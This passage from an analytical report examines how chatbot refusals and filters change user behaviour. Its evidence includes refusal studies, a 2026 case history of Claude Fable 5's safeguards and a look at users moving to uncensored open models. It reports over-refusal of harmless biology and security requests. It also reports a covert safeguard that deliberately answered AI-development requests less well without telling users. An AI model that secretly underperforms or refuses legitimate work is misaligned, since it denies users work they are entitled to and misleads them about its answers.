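The two experiments seem to conflict, since a single refusal in Zheng's study sharply reduced people's willingness to continue. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues asked participants immediately after the refusal, whereas Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 answers. If timing matters, the 3-point drop overstates the lasting effect. But the reasons for refusing in Nahar's study were missing or conflicting information, which don't imply that the user asked for something improper. People may mind a refusal less when the chatbot lacks the information than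 when it treats the question as improper.

### Refusals that judge the user

Current refusals often express disapproval. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals by the reason given. About 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could do, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% cited a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

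The older style of refusal wasn't necessarily gentler. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, a study of the language of refusals, Zappavigna (2025) argues that chatbots were regulating users' morals, although they opened with apologies.

If Penney's theory holds for chatbots, these disapproving refusals should change later requests more than neutral ones do. Li and colleagues show that such refusals are common, but they studied only the models' words, not how users react to them. Their prompts were also harmful, so some disapproval was appropriate. They don't show whether models use the same tone when they refuse a legitimate request.

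Pasch's votes come closest to a test, since voters rejected ethical refusals more often than technical ones. One explanation is that voters resent being judged. Another is that a technical refusal often involves a task the rival model can't do well either, such as giving today's gold price, so the voter has less reason to prefer the rival's answer.

Zheng's results count somewhat against the idea that people accept a chatbot's view of what is proper. Participants rated refusals as less ethically appropriate than full answers, by 2.36 points when the refusal gave no reason and by 1.45 points when it did. They might accept the chatbot's view more readily if they already had doubts about the request, such as one for a joke about a recent disaster.

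A filter block is usually blunter than an explained refusal. About 2% of the requests in Li's study ended in an error showing that a safety filter had stopped them, which the researchers call, in some ways, the barest refusal possible. If the experiments and Penney's theory are both right, people would find a filter's notice more annoying than an explained refusal but learn less from it about what they shouldn't ask. These studies didn't test whether the two effects occur together.

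Tone may matter most to people in distress. Li and colleagues found that around 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal. Both groups rated the psychological impact of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Across both groups, the average rating was higher for long-term impact (4.07) than for short-term impact (3.49).

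These ratings are milder than might be expected, given that the researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit posts, which they acknowledge were mostly negative. Some raters evidently thought that a refusal could help the user in the long run, for instance by sending them to a human. The user may still experience such a refusal as a loss at the time.

### Comedians at work

Writers can describe how a refusal affects their work, which a rating scale doesn't capture. The most detailed accounts come from *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024), which reports on workshops held with 20 professional comedians in 2023, at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience in groups.

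Several participants said the chatbot had stopped them. One, whose material is often dark in places, said that it "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide" and stopped producing anything. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A third pointed out that the model had refused to write a monologue from an Asian woman's perspective but wrote one from a white man's. The comparison was informal, and trained refusals depend partly on chance, but the result is consistent with the audits in which filters wrongly flagged text about some groups more than others.

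One comedian couldn't use "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to reword the request, which they described as "having to use the language of the oppressor." The reworded request went through, so the conversation would probably be logged as successful, even though rewording took extra effort and made the language less precise. The comedian thought that people of colour would have to do this more often because the restricted topics matter more to them.

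Others said that the restrictions made the chatbot less useful even when it didn't openly refuse. One complained that it took the gay language out of a show whose premise was who decides what is politically correct. Another said that comedians normally write offensive or clumsy material first and decide later what to cut, but the AI began cutting before there was anything to explore. This supports the earlier concern about half-formed ideas.

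At least seven of the 20 comedians said they had trouble with sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes, but in the published comments none describes giving up any of these genres. This isn't surprising, because professionals with an established style can write dark jokes without a chatbot, and the study didn't follow them after the workshop. The results support the claim that refusals interrupt and change comic writing, but they don't show that anyone stopped writing these kinds of jokes.

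Even if some of the comedians later stopped using AI for comedy, refusals might not be the reason. Many found the jokes poor, and six called the output bland or generic. The tools scored an average of 54.6 for supporting creativity, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Safety training may have caused some of the blandness, but the comedians also blamed the AI's lack of personal experience and a live audience, which looser restrictions wouldn't fix.

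The tools were the August to December 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard, and today's models write and refuse differently. The comedians' descriptions of their own methods are likely to stay relevant longer than their complaints about particular words, because a newer model doesn't change how a comedian finds a joke.

### Fear of a block and fear of being watched

A user may avoid raising a subject with a chatbot because they expect a refusal, or because they don't want the company to have a record of what they asked. Filtering is responsible only for the first, but a survey question such as "Are there things you avoid discussing with chatbots?" would not separate the two.

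Two recent American surveys concern the second reason. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

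In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 chatbot users which kinds of personal information they hesitated to share. Most chose credit card numbers (95%) and medical information (70%). Fewer chose political affiliation (28.5%), sexual orientation (19%) or religion (19%).

The figure for political affiliation is the most relevant to political writing. If more than a quarter of users hesitate to tell a chatbot their affiliation, some may also hesitate to ask for a speech or satirical sketch that would reveal it. However, people can ask for satire without stating their own views, and neither survey asked whether they avoid topics because they expect a block. Stated reluctance also calls for caution, because many of Tran and colleagues' respondents did discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots.

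The two fears should lead to different behaviour. People who fear a record of their chats will leave out names, diagnoses and other personal details but may still ask for a gruesome murder scene, while people who expect a block will drop or soften the scene but may describe their own illness at length. The two fears also need different remedies. Tran and colleagues found that people objected less to the sharing of their chats when someone had asked for their consent, made the data anonymous or removed personal details, but these measures would not help a novelist whose scene keeps triggering a filter.

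The fears overlap for people, such as security researchers, who worry that a blocked request counts against their account. Better privacy protection might lead them to censor themselves less, even if the filter blocked as much as before.

### Who takes part, and who has already left

People's own accounts are the only direct source on requests they considered but never typed. They can also reveal that someone reworded a prompt that looks ordinary in a log, as the comedian's account did. They are good evidence that a behaviour exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

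One problem is that a satirist will probably remember the sketch a chatbot refused, but not the twenty weak premises that never seemed worth typing. If users give up low-value requests first, as the simple model of the decision to ask predicts, the requests they give up are mostly the ones they're least likely to recall. They may also misremember why they stopped asking, and blame a filter when they stopped because the jokes were bad.

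The choice of participants can distort the answers further. Chatbot Arena attracts people who enjoy comparing models. Almost three quarters of Nahar's participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. Gumusel and colleagues recruited through social media and acquaintances, and they acknowledge that their sample, 83% of whom were under 45, is younger than the American population. Mirowski and colleagues chose comedians who already used AI, which they say probably made the opinions more favourable than those of comedians in general.

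Samples like these leave out people who quit using chatbots after a few refusals. Suppose 100 people try to write political satire with a chatbot. Refusals lead 30 of them to quit chatbots altogether, and 7 of the remaining 70 stop using them for satire. A survey of current users would find that 10% had stopped using AI for satire, when the true figure is 37% of the original 100.

Other choices exaggerate the problem. People with a grievance are more likely to post about it, so examples from Reddit will overrepresent bad experiences. Researchers can also prompt complaints. Before their workshops began, Mirowski and colleagues expected to hear about censorship, and they included moderation among the discussion topics. The comedians' specific examples are still informative, but the number who complained depends partly on what they were asked.

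These biases run in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Interviewing people who have stopped using chatbots would fill the largest gap, but they are harder to find, and their memory of why they left becomes less reliable over time.

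## Two filters changed in public: Claude Fable 5 and Gemini in 2026

When a company changes a filter on a known date, researchers can compare what users asked for before and after without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 four times in the three months after its launch and announced every change, which probably makes it the best-documented case of a deployed filter. However, the company has mostly published how often its filters were triggered, and that number can fall either because the filters improved or because people stopped making the requests that triggered them.

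### A launch with deliberately broad filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security organisations. Fable 5's filters could redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts to train a rival model on its answers, to the less capable Opus 4.8. Users could see when this happened. At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

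Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic confirmed in August that this was intentional. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

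This was an extreme use of the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose. In cybersecurity, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, so only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. The margin also serves as a buffer, because a request that barely gets past a broad filter is probably harmless.

Anthropic made the filters so broad mainly to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months, since a precise classifier takes many rounds of testing. This is a good argument as far as the immediate effects on users go. A lawyer could use the new model in June instead of August, and a biologist whose question the filter redirected got an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already available, so neither lost an answer they would have had if the release had been delayed.

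But a bad first experience can put people off permanently. A biologist who gave up on Fable in June would have met the narrower filter first if Anthropic had waited to release the model. An early release with a broad filter could be worse for that biologist than a late one.

The fallback reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Even when a block is certain, Opus still answers, so any question worth asking Opus is still worth asking. The user may, however, stop choosing Fable. According to Anthropic's help page, the chat stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back, and switching back can trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. For someone who mostly asks about biology, it's less trouble to select Opus from the start.

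### A low average and a blocked field

Outside testers soon showed how unevenly the burden fell. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives both sets of scores:

| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
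|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The overall index changed by only about a fifth of a point, evidently because the filters block few of its questions. A company that chose its model by the index would therefore see almost no difference, even though Fable would refuse more than a third of a university science department's questions.

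The 55.56% score applies to developers who use the programming interface without setting up a fallback, because they get no answer when a question is blocked. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus takes over automatically, and with its help the system still got 93% of the GPQA questions right.

A small anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a better idea of which questions the filter blocked. The tester sent Fable 5 a total of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects:

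| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The tester concluded that the filter blocked school biology more than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four could be chance. The overall rate of 36% also means little, since it depends on how many subjects the tester chose from biology and chemistry. The test shows convincingly that the filter blocked most introductory biology questions but not questions in unrelated subjects.

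The blocks in this test came with an error message saying the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A student who gets that message after a request about giraffes will probably try again if they think the filter is broken, but not if they think biology is off limits.

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions also averages over uneven rates. If nearly every biology question led to a fallback, biology can't have come up in much more than 5% of sessions. Suppose 30,000 of a million sessions include a biology question, and 95% of those fall back, compared with 1% of the others. The filters would then trigger in 38,200 sessions, or 3.8%. If everyone who asks about biology stopped using Fable, the average would fall to 1% without any change to the filters.

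The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were seeing refusals of harmless questions. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, gave one of the few first-hand accounts from somebody whose work the filters affected. *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (The Context, 2026) quotes Palmiotti as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. This is good evidence that the filter got in the way of ordinary security work, but it doesn't show whether Palmiotti reworded the requests, settled for Opus or stopped asking.

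### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The angriest objections were about a safeguard that very few people could have encountered. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described a limit on requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but deliberately less well than it could, and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

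Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a work tool in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the restrictions would also slow research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

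These critics were reacting to a policy they had just read about, and none of the remarks Goldman quotes describes a particular request that went wrong. The remarks are therefore weak evidence about how often the safeguard misfired, though the critics' objection in principle doesn't depend on how often it did.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of the trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

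Like the hidden refusals in the audits, a weakened answer that nobody notices shouldn't discourage anyone, but that changes once users know such a safeguard exists. Suppose 5% of Fable's answers about AI engineering are poor for ordinary reasons and the safeguard spoils another 1%. One in six poor answers is then deliberate, and the user can't tell which. Rewording the question doesn't help much, because a better second answer might only mean the first was an ordinary mistake. A cautious engineer might stop using Fable for AI engineering altogether, although the safeguard affects very little of it. With a visible fallback, the engineer at least knows which answers to trust. The visible version seems likely to do less damage unless false positives rise a great deal.

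### Tighter in July, looser by September

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't publish the size of the increase.

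A later benchmark gives some idea of how much such errors hinder programmers, even with a fallback. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's scores for two versions of one model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks include physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the more heavily filtered Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened, although paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 5.1 points.

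By August, Fable's caution about biology had become a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions users whose sessions had stopped mid-task. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that its biology classifier learns from, so that they made detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It introduced the retrained classifier on 6 August and announced the next day that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing.

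The improvement mostly helped doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A student who had given up on Fable in June therefore had much more reason than a virologist to try again in August.

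Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. It told users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, though not write code to exploit them.

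The filters remained fairly strict. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity skills, and that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it too has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

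### What a drop in fallbacks can mean

The number of fallbacks is the number of requests multiplied by the share that the filter blocks. Either can fall. Suppose that users sent Fable 5 a total of 100,000 biology requests in a week before the August change and 95% fell back. An 85% drop leaves 14,250 fallbacks, and all of these invented outcomes fit:

| What happened | Biology requests | Share that fell back | Fallbacks |
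|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter, same demand | 100,000 | 14.25% | 14,250 |
| Same filter, fewer attempts | 15,000 | 95% | 14,250 |
| Better filter, fewer attempts | 50,000 | 28.5% | 14,250 |
| Better filter, users return | 200,000 | about 7.1% | 14,250 |

The second outcome would be very bad for users, while the fourth would be good for them. We can't tell from the 85% figure which outcome is closest to what happened, because Anthropic hasn't published the number of biology requests or the share that fell back before and after the change.

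The second outcome is unlikely to explain the 85%, because the words "in our testing" suggest that Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same requests. If so, the filter became more permissive. But such a test would not measure whether users changed their behaviour. If the test requests came from July's traffic, they would also include few of the questions that people had stopped asking.

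In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction applied to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it said the figure applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower claim could mean a much smaller overall reduction. For example, if half of the 95,000 fallbacks came from elementary questions and half from professional research, cutting only the first half by 85% would reduce the total by 42.5%.

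"False positive" is ambiguous too. In August, Anthropic used it for harmless requests inside the safety margin, which the filter blocks by design. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. By that definition, a harmless request that the company chose to block might not count, though the user still loses the answer. Blocks also fall when a company starts allowing a task it used to block on purpose, as Anthropic did with the search for vulnerabilities, even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

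Interventions per session also fall if a security researcher moves all vulnerability work to another tool but keeps Claude Code for everything else. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, one company founder said customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, which suggests this is a realistic possibility. Fallback counts can also miss people who stay. Once a conversation has switched to Opus, later biology questions go straight to Opus and aren't counted as Fable fallbacks. Questions from people who have learned to choose Opus themselves aren't counted either.

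Anthropic also didn't publish the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier fails to catch. It said only that it had checked that the new biology classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. The rewritten rules and new training data make a real improvement plausible, but raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, while letting more harmful requests through. Without the miss rate for each version, outsiders can't work out how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from looser filtering.

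We also don't know whether the people who had given up heard about the change and came back. Jokes about the old filter had spread widely and could have put off people who had never had a request blocked. Constantin quotes one observer who joked after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

### What else changed at the same time

Even if Anthropic published weekly counts of biology and security requests, the counts would be hard to interpret, because nearly every time a filter changed, something else that affects demand changed too.

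| Date in 2026 | Safeguards | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Broad filters at launch | A new model, and 30-day storage of business customers' data |
| 10 June | Anthropic promises to make the AI-development safeguard visible | Public anger over the hidden version |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity filter | Return after 19 days; subscribers need usage credits after 7 July |
| 6 August | Narrower biology filter | By now, biology requests fall back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 |
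| 1 September | Narrower cybersecurity filter; search for vulnerabilities allowed | A more capable model, lower running costs and looser storage rules for eligible businesses |
| 9 November | Strong safeguards remain in Fable 5.2 | A faster, cheaper model and wider access programmes |

The suspension is the biggest problem for a comparison. Fable 5 was available for only three days before it was suspended, and many requests from those days would have come from people trying out a famous new model. Some of those who found another tool during the next 19 days presumably stayed with it, whatever they thought of the filters.

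The effects of price and the filter are hard to separate. In the simple model of the decision to ask, a higher price and a higher chance of a block both discourage low-value requests first. When subscribers had to start paying for Fable through usage credits after 7 July, casual questions about biology should have fallen even if nobody minded the filter. Price had the opposite effect in September, when Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work billed by usage. A rise in security requests that month could come from the lower price, the better model, the narrower filter or all three.

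The storage rules matter because some people avoid a subject for fear of leaving a record. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days. From September, eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 without that storage. If a hospital then began sending more medical questions, the reason might have been the storage change rather than the filter.

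Competing products also make it harder to isolate the filters' effect on what users wrote. When Fable 5.1 came out, users were already expecting OpenAI's Astra, and Anthropic's own Opus 5 gave biologists a decent alternative with less restrictive filters. The biology filter began to allow more coursework in August, shortly before many schools and universities reopened, so homework questions would probably have increased anyway.

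The staggered release of the August update could have helped separate these causes. Anthropic changed the biology classifier first in its own apps and on its developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A new school term or a rival's launch should affect all of these at about the same time. If biology requests had risen first on the platforms that got the new filter first, and other requests had not, that would have been fairly good evidence that people were responding to the filter.

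Such a comparison would be imperfect because the delay may have been too short for people to notice the change, and the cloud companies' customers are mostly businesses, which don't ask the same questions as students. It may also be too late to make the comparison, because Anthropic said at launch that it would delete business customers' stored data after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic would need to have kept weekly counts by subject.

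Even a clean result would apply mainly to people asking about science and security. Fable's special filters weren't aimed at satire or dark comedy, and a biologist who wants a correct answer may respond to a block differently from a comedian with a half-formed joke.

### The reports about Gemini

Google's Gemini app might offer a better test for fiction, but the evidence that its filters changed is too weak to use. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on the anonymous website The AI Downside, claims that Google tightened the filters without notice in late August. The article is dated 8 September, but it dates one user's report to 9 August in one passage and 9 September in another. Most of its other evidence comes from forum complaints and app reviews, which can show that some people were angry but not what Google changed.

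If Google or an independent tester confirmed the change, the most useful evidence would be the number and kinds of stories people requested in the weeks before and after it. A fall in the app's store rating would be much weaker evidence, since people can give an app one star and keep using it as before.

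## Whether blocked users move to unfiltered tools

A novelist whose murder scene is blocked can take the same scene to another tool. Such displacement takes three forms:

- The user keeps their usual assistant and opens a second tool only for the tasks it blocks.
- The user leaves the service altogether.
- The user downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained numbers that make it work, and runs it on their own computer.

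A company can easily miss users who move only certain tasks to unfiltered tools, because they are still active customers. Running a model at home leaves almost no trace beyond the download.

Open-weight models often refuse requests too, because most are trained to. In the Oversight Board's tests, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models, all open-weight, refused far more political writing than Grok 4 Fast, which is closed. A user tired of refusals may therefore get fewer from a permissive company's closed model than from a downloaded open-weight one.

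### A second tool for the blocked task

An angry blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), gives the clearest account of a block that led somebody to switch tools. techtipsy, a software developer, asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. It found one with a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic exempts approved security professionals, but techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage. They switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, running on European servers. It confirmed the problem, helped to fix it and checked the repair.

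The post describes every step, from the legitimate request to the block to finishing the same task elsewhere. It's good evidence that displacement happens, but one person's account can't show how often. Nothing in it suggests that techtipsy stopped using Claude Code for other work.

Evidence of a wider movement is weaker. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Those customers had presumably chosen a routing service because they already wanted more than one model, and Perla's business benefits when people don't depend on a single supplier. Perla also described what customers wanted rather than what they did, and gave no numbers.

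Many chatbot users already have another service to turn to. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chatbots in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months. Grok was the only service whose users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5. Censorship accounted for 15.3% of answers about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, second only to made-up facts.

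These results fit the idea that some people pick a permissive service to avoid refusals. But only 26 people rated Grok, and only six had switched to it as their main tool. Awan and colleagues didn't ask whether a refusal had led anyone to add a second service. Their sample is also a poor guide to fiction or satire, since only four of the 171 people who gave their occupation were writers or content creators.

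People probably use a second tool for blocked tasks more often than they leave their usual assistant, and a calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose someone sends 100 requests and a filter blocks five. An answer from the usual assistant is worth 10, one from a less restrictive tool is worth 9, and one from the fallback model is worth 8.

| What the user does | Total value if blocked requests get no answer | Total value if they fall back |
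|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the usual assistant | 950 | 990 |
| Moves everything to the other tool | 900 | 900 |
| Uses the other tool for the five blocked requests | 995 | 995 |

A user is better off moving all their requests to an unfiltered tool only if the filter stops more than 10 in 100, or more than 50 in 100 if there is a fallback model. A fallback also reduces the gain from opening a second tool from 45 to 5, which is too little for many people to bother. A biologist who tried Fable 5 in June, when nearly every biology question went to the fallback, had much more reason to leave than somebody who asked about biology once a week. The fallback helps only if it answers, and techtipsy complained that the older model resisted the security work too.

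### Fiction and companion apps

Apps for fiction and companionship have tightened their filters several times, and their users have complained loudly. The earliest well-known case is AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model continues the player's story. In 2021 its maker, Latitude, acted against stories with non-consensual sexual content and sexual content involving children. According to *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023), it used strict moderation, automatic flagging and monitoring of private stories. Many players felt the system had flagged them unfairly, for text within the guidelines or text the model had produced almost unprompted.

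The players lost trust in the system, but there are no figures for how many left. Even with figures, it would be hard to tell why they left, because two unwelcome changes arrived together. A player might have quit because the filter blocked a harmless battle scene, or because they didn't want an employee reading their private stories, which would have been a reason to leave even if the filter had made no mistakes.

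According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a feature of paid subscriptions, worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". The paper says the company partly reversed its decision on 24 March, when it let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

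The reversal within seven weeks suggests that the company took its customers' anger seriously, but it doesn't show how many had left or where they went. The case also differs from a false positive because Replika had withdrawn a whole category of content on purpose. Users couldn't have got the feature back by rewording their messages, and subscribers had lost something they paid for.

Users of companion apps may be less likely to switch to an unfiltered tool than equally angry users of other tools, because a rival app can offer erotic roleplay but not the companion they have talked to for a year. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises research by De Freitas and colleagues on the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. After both updates, users wrote more negatively, described the change more often as a loss and expressed more desire to have the old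 version back.

The cut-off date for Replika's restoration would allow a better test than the complaints do. People who signed up on 31 January and on 1 February were probably very similar, but only the first group was offered the old version. If the first group stayed longer after 24 March, that would be fairly strong evidence that loosening the restriction kept people from leaving. Only the company has the account records needed to check this.

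On Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, users often couldn't tell whether a filter had changed. One asked on Reddit, "Was the filter reinforced this month?" and complained that even a kiss on the neck no longer got through. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, dissatisfaction often followed a perceived tightening of limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense roleplay. Such posts commonly asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly because those platforms allowed more erotic content and moderated less.

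This is the best evidence that filters lead users of these apps to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that they leave. People who had quietly accepted the limits also had little reason to post. The complaints mainly concern sexual roleplay, so they are weak evidence of what a crime novelist or a political satirist would do.

An app's developer can switch all of its users to an unfiltered model. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes a test of an AI that ran a fantasy game through OpenAI's programming interface. Content filters significantly affected some players' experience, particularly in combat, and the paper suggests using a self-hosted model without a restrictive filter. If a commercial studio followed that suggestion, thousands of players might move to an unfiltered model without choosing to or noticing.

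### Roleplay on open models

The largest body of usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one account. Its users can switch models easily, so it is a good place to look for displacement. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled. Closed models' share of all roleplay tokens on the service fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year.

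Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters constrain these models less. The timing and direction fit that explanation, but the researchers had only metadata, such as which model handled a request and how long the request was. The subject labels came from an automated classifier that processed about 0.25% of the prompts. The researchers never saw the prompts themselves, and they couldn't tell whether a closed model had refused anybody first.

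Closed models' share of roleplay can also fall without any users leaving. If closed models kept handling 70 units of roleplay while open models grew from 30 units to about 97, the closed share would fall from 70% to 42%. The growth could come from newcomers who had never tried a closed model. To find out whether refusals drove users away, OpenRouter would have to follow individual accounts and check whether those that moved their roleplay to open models had recently received refusals.

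Kireyev and Vitorino used their statistical model of Chatbot Arena votes to study how refusals affect the whole market. They found that closed models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to apply the same moderation policy, their model suggests, the closed companies could gain market share, because open models would lose their main advantage on those prompts. This supports the economic logic of displacement but doesn't show that it happens, since voting for an open model's answer in the Arena isn't the same as switching to that model.

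### What the download counts measure

Some people modify open-weight models so that they no longer refuse, and publish the results. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which make the models easier to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count, identified 11,598 models without refusals on the same site, downloaded 15,461 times on average.

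Multiplying those last two figures gives about 179 million downloads, but that total is a poor measure of how many people use the models. One person may download dozens of models to compare them, and a program can fetch the same model every time it starts. However, one download can also serve everyone who uses an app built on that model. The average doesn't describe a typical model well either, because a single popular one had more than 2.5 million downloads.

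Models don't record what people write with them, so Garcia and colleagues also looked at 1,643 software projects that use or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Sexual roleplay or stories accounted for 92 projects, under 6%. The researchers classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

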